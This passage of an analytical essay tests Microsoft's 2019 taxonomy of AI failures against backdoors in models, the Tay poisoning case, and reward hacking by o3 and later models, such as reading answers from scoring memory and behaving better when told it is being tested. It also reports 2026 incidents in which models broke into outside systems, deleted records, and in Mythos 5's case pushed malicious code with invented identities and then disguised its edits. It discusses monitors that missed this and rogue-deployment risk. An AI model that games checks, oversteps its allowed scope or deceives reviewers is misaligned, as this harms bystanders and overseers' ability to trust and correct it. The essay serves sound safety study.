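There is more direct evidence for ordinary models. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet. They consider these backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, because attackers can exploit either. Scanners designed to detect planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315.

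When a scanner finds a natural backdoor, users looking for sabotage may consider the result a false alarm, although anyone looking for weaknesses would want to know about it. In one round of TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, up to 40% of 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, according to *EX-RAY* (2021). The programme's final report (2026) still treats this as a major concern.

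Research on accidental failures has helped with defences against backdoor attacks. Models often learn patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the link between water birds and water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) interprets a backdoor trigger as a pattern of this kind that somebody introduced on purpose. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) uses the same idea to build a defence for language-processing models.

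The right response still depends on where the trigger came from. A company that finds a planted backdoor should stop trusting whoever supplied the model. *EX-RAY* argues that natural backdoors, such as those between two similar species of bird, are inevitable and that a model's creators should not be blamed for them. Users can keep such a model if they allow for its mistakes.

### Entries that overlap

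Some of the intentional and unintentional failures on Microsoft's list have no counterpart in the other category. Reward hacking and side effects, which are unintentional, result from a reward that leaves something out, and none of the eleven attacks depends on such an omission. Model stealing, which is an attack, works even when the model answers every query correctly, and a customer is unlikely to copy a model by mistake.

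Some of the attacks overlap with each other, because their names describe different aspects of an attack:

| What the name describes | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Technique | Perturbation, poisoning, reprogramming |
| What the attacker obtains | Model inversion, membership inference, model stealing |
| Place | Physical adversarial examples |
| Actor | Malicious provider |
| Channel | Supply chain, software dependencies |
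| What the attacker leaves in the model | Backdoor |

A physical adversarial example is a perturbation applied to an object instead of a file. In the paper version of the taxonomy, the comment on access for this entry only refers to the analysis above it. A backdoor can enter a model through poisoned data, a download or both. Siva Kumar and colleagues begin by comparing backdoors to supply chain attacks and use the same study by Gu and colleagues as the example for both. Their example of a malicious provider also involves "a backdoored algorithm".

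A single attack can fit several entries in the taxonomy. Suppose an attacker trains a traffic sign detector on doctored photographs and uploads it to a public collection, and a carmaker downloads it. The attacker then puts a sticker on a stop sign, and a car using the detector drives past without stopping. This is poisoning, a supply chain attack and a backdoor, and arguably a physical adversarial example too. Anyone counting incidents by entry could count it four times. Separate fields for technique, channel, actor and place would avoid this repeated counting, much as the fields in Microsoft's 2025 red-team framework do.

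### The case of Tay

Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, could be classified as either an intentional or an unintentional failure. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify it as poisoning.

The Tay incident could also reasonably be classified as incomplete testing, because developers can realistically expect abusive users on a public social network. In its blog post about the incident, which the taxonomy cites, Microsoft said it had tested Tay under a variety of conditions but had made a critical oversight about this attack.

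How users steered Tay is only partly known. News reports described people telling it to "repeat after me" and then dictating offensive sentences. If Tay simply repeated them, those tweets did not result from poisoning, because nothing in the model had to change. In its post, Microsoft blamed a vulnerability but did not explain it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was repeating.

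Tay's failure can be labeled both poisoning, because of what the users did, and incomplete testing, because of what Microsoft failed to do. But if realistic test conditions include hostile users, incomplete testing could apply to almost any attack on a public system. Excluding hostile users would keep intentional and unintentional failures separate, but would make the tests unrealistic for a chatbot like Tay.

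Checking messages before Tay learned from them would have helped against both a coordinated group and merely rude users, though the group could have reworded its messages to get past a simple check.

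## Whether an AI system's own deliberate acts fit either half

In July 2026 a language model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. No developer, tester or attacker had asked it to do this, whereas Tay's users meant to make Tay misbehave. The incident does not clearly fit either of Microsoft's 2019 definitions. An intentional failure requires an adversary trying to subvert the system, and the only candidate here is the system itself. An unintentional failure has no adversary, but inventing people to fool a reviewer is quite different from an accidental error such as misreading a stop sign in fog.

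### Reward hacking by language models

The taxonomy classifies reward hacking as unintentional, which suited the systems of the time. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers, gives the example of a program that played the boat racing game CoastRunners. The program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not know that it was cheating. Language models can often describe what their designers wanted, but METR found that they cheated anyway.

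Most of its examples come from o3, an OpenAI model. When METR asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and returned it. The program also stopped the software from measuring how long the work really took. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

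METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could usually see the whole scoring function. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR probably undercounted, because its two detection methods each missed cases that the other found.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results: 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt said not to cheat, 70% when it said not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for methods the designer likely intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be chance. The rate was 70% when the prompt said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's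 disease, though METR thought o3 might have recognized that claim as false. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a comparable way on its tests, even though people could earn money for a good score.

Cheating remained common in some models during 2026. In June, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. By December, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the safety company Gray Swan had measured a reward hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly. In one of its examples, an agent clearing space in a shared store deletes a file that another team is using, which would count as a side effect on Microsoft's list.

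A low rate in a test doesn't prove that a model has stopped cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same statement hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Telling an image classifier about a test would not make it more accurate in fog, so Fable 5.2's cheating is a different kind of failure from most of those in the unintentional half.

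Learning to reward hack may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Rogero cites an Anthropic study in which learning to reward hack drastically increased deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose clearly in training runs where a model learned to hack and did not rise in the others. But when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as those that didn't.

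Reward hacking does not always lead to broader misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned several hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, without becoming more broadly misaligned. Results may differ partly because a hack leads to more misalignment when the model learns it as a breach of the rules, as the effect of the prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* suggests. Microsoft's entry on reward hacking does not distinguish permitted hacks from forbidden ones, because it compares only the stated reward with the intended one.

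### The incidents of 2026

During 2026 several models went beyond the limits of their tests and affected outsiders. In July OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and test data, and several other victims. Rogero writes that the models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests.

Anthropic investigated four incidents involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope.

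- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
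- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts after concluding that it was on a replica of the internet. It stopped when it realised that it was not.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. It changed its assessment after more tests. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the model had been reckless. Anthropic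 found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

#### The attack on a software project

The attempt to insert malicious code into a stranger's project happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

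In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within its scope, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the model also went outside the scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

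AISI (2026) examined Mythos 5's reasoning in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, a model's earlier work is condensed into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

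With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued to attack or prepare an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but say this is difficult to establish.

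#### How often other models do the same

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they searched its written reasoning for the main explanation.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
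| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. The newer Anthropic models' good scores are also hard to interpret, because those models often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better in a real exercise, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

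### The same attack from two sides

The software project's maintainer and the organisations responsible for Mythos 5 would classify the attack differently, and both would apply Microsoft's definitions correctly.

| | Maintainer | Anthropic and AISI |
|---|---|---|
| System concerned | The software project | Mythos 5 |
| Was anyone trying to subvert it? | Yes, whoever controlled the accounts | No |
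| Half of the 2019 taxonomy | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Closest entries | 9 supply chain | 12 reward hacking, 13 side effects, 17 incomplete testing |
| Immediate response | Refuse the code and check what else the accounts submitted | Stop the tests and find out why the model did it |

The submission was malicious and its supporters were fake. The right response would have been the same if a criminal had written the code, so the maintainer doesn't need a theory about machine intentions. Entry 9 fits only roughly, since it concerns models that people download and the project was apparently ordinary software.

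Several entries in the taxonomy's unintentional half also fit. The model looked for the secret in a way its testers did not want, and put a bystander at risk in doing so. Incomplete testing fits too, since Anthropic acknowledged in its September assessment that it had never tested an exercise that both gave mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope.

Microsoft's taxonomy can therefore classify the incident if its user first specifies which system failed, because an intentional failure of one system can be an unintentional failure of another. But this doesn't work for o3, which tampered with the software that scored its own work. The model and the scoring software belong to the same test, so there is no separate system that was attacked. Either way, one part of the system subverted another, and no person wanted it to.

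### The case for calling such acts unintentional

One answer is that these failures belong in the unintentional half because the taxonomy is about human intent. Siva Kumar and colleagues defined an intentional failure by what an adversary wants, and in these cases no person wanted the outcome. On this reading, "unintentional" describes the failure from the developers' point of view, however much planning the model did.

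The word "deliberate" may also be too strong. AISI calls certain shortcuts by models cheating, but "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". Anthropic admitted that in July it had too readily inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed. The same caution should apply to claims that a model knew it was doing harm. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

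One of Anthropic's experiments makes Mythos 5's behavior look less like scheming. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A person who had decided to break the rules would probably be harder to stop and slower to forget the instruction. The model may have kept going because of its own recent activity.

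Human decisions also contributed a great deal. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents involved different failures, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. Describing the incidents mainly as acts of a model could distract from the people who gave it internet access.

The cause of the behaviour is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task. If so, the cause is a faulty reward, which the unintentional half covers. But their evidence is indirect, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning did not become more frequent during the reinforcement learning runs it examined.

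The argument from human intent helps decide whom to hold responsible, but it is much less helpful to engineers because these failures can change in response to countermeasures, unlike fog or broken vases. Rogero describes agents that looked for another route to the answers after developers blocked the first. METR warns that if developers penalise every hack their monitor catches, a model may learn hacks that the monitor misses. Such a model resembles an attacker in this respect, so developers need to test for these failures with security methods even if they classify them as unintentional.

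### Google DeepMind's four areas

One proposed fix is to make the model's own misconduct a separate category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in 2025 by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes four areas of risk from advanced AI. It separates misuse from misalignment according to whether the user or the AI system is the adversary, because the two call for different defences.

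| Area | What happens | Nearest place in the 2019 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm | Usually none, as with a voice generator used for fraud |
| Misalignment | The system does something that it knows its developer did not intend | Reward hacking, in part |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | Most of the unintentional half |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, though none of them is individually at fault | None |

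The division could not replace Microsoft's list. Someone who copies a model from its answers, for example, has not told it to harm anybody, so model stealing is not misuse in this sense. Shah and colleagues also say that their areas can overlap and do not cover everything. But their distinction between misalignment and mistakes is an improvement for classifying a model's own acts, because it separates the CoastRunners program, which had no concept of a race, from o3, whose answers stated ten times out of ten that its plan went against the user's intention.

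This definition is hard to apply because it is hard to decide what a model knows. Opus 4.7 thought the company it attacked was part of the exercise, so by this definition it made a mistake, although Anthropic calls its behaviour misaligned because it was reckless. The internal research model also made a mistake, at least until it realised where it was. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. In AISI's replays, it attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm a real person. The attack was misalignment if that answer counts as knowledge, but the case is much less clear if the model did not use that knowledge while working.

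A model's answers also change with the question. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. Investigators would need to agree on how to question a model before they could apply Shah's distinction consistently.

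A field for the model's apparent knowledge, with "unclear" as an option, would let an investigator classify AISI's incident without deciding what Mythos 5 believed. It would also distinguish the developers' intent from the model's conduct, which a single label cannot do.

### Agents as insiders

In October 2026 Microsoft advised companies to treat AI agents as insiders who may err or be compromised. Errors, such as deleting the wrong file, roughly match the unintentional half of its 2019 list, while an agent that follows a scammer's hidden instruction fits the intentional half. Security staff also worry about a third kind of insider, an employee who hasn't been tricked but breaks the rules anyway. Mythos 5's attack on the software project looks most like the work of this third kind, though the model was trying to do its job, not to enrich itself.

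The comparison is useful mainly because employers can limit the damage an insider does without knowing the insider's intentions. They can restrict each person's access, keep records and require a second person to approve risky actions. Shah and colleagues recommend similar measures for a model that may be misaligned. Such measures would have helped in 2026. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and AISI now requires a positive reason for allowing internet access.

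METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. The conclusion concerns what the agents could have done, and METR allowed companies to withhold information and to leave the study without public notice. The report nonetheless considers the agents' motive, whereas Microsoft's taxonomy considers motive only in people.

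Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on reasoning that described the environment as simulated and nobody as being at risk. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Companies that follow Microsoft's advice should check what an agent does against what it has permission to do, and give much less weight to its explanation.
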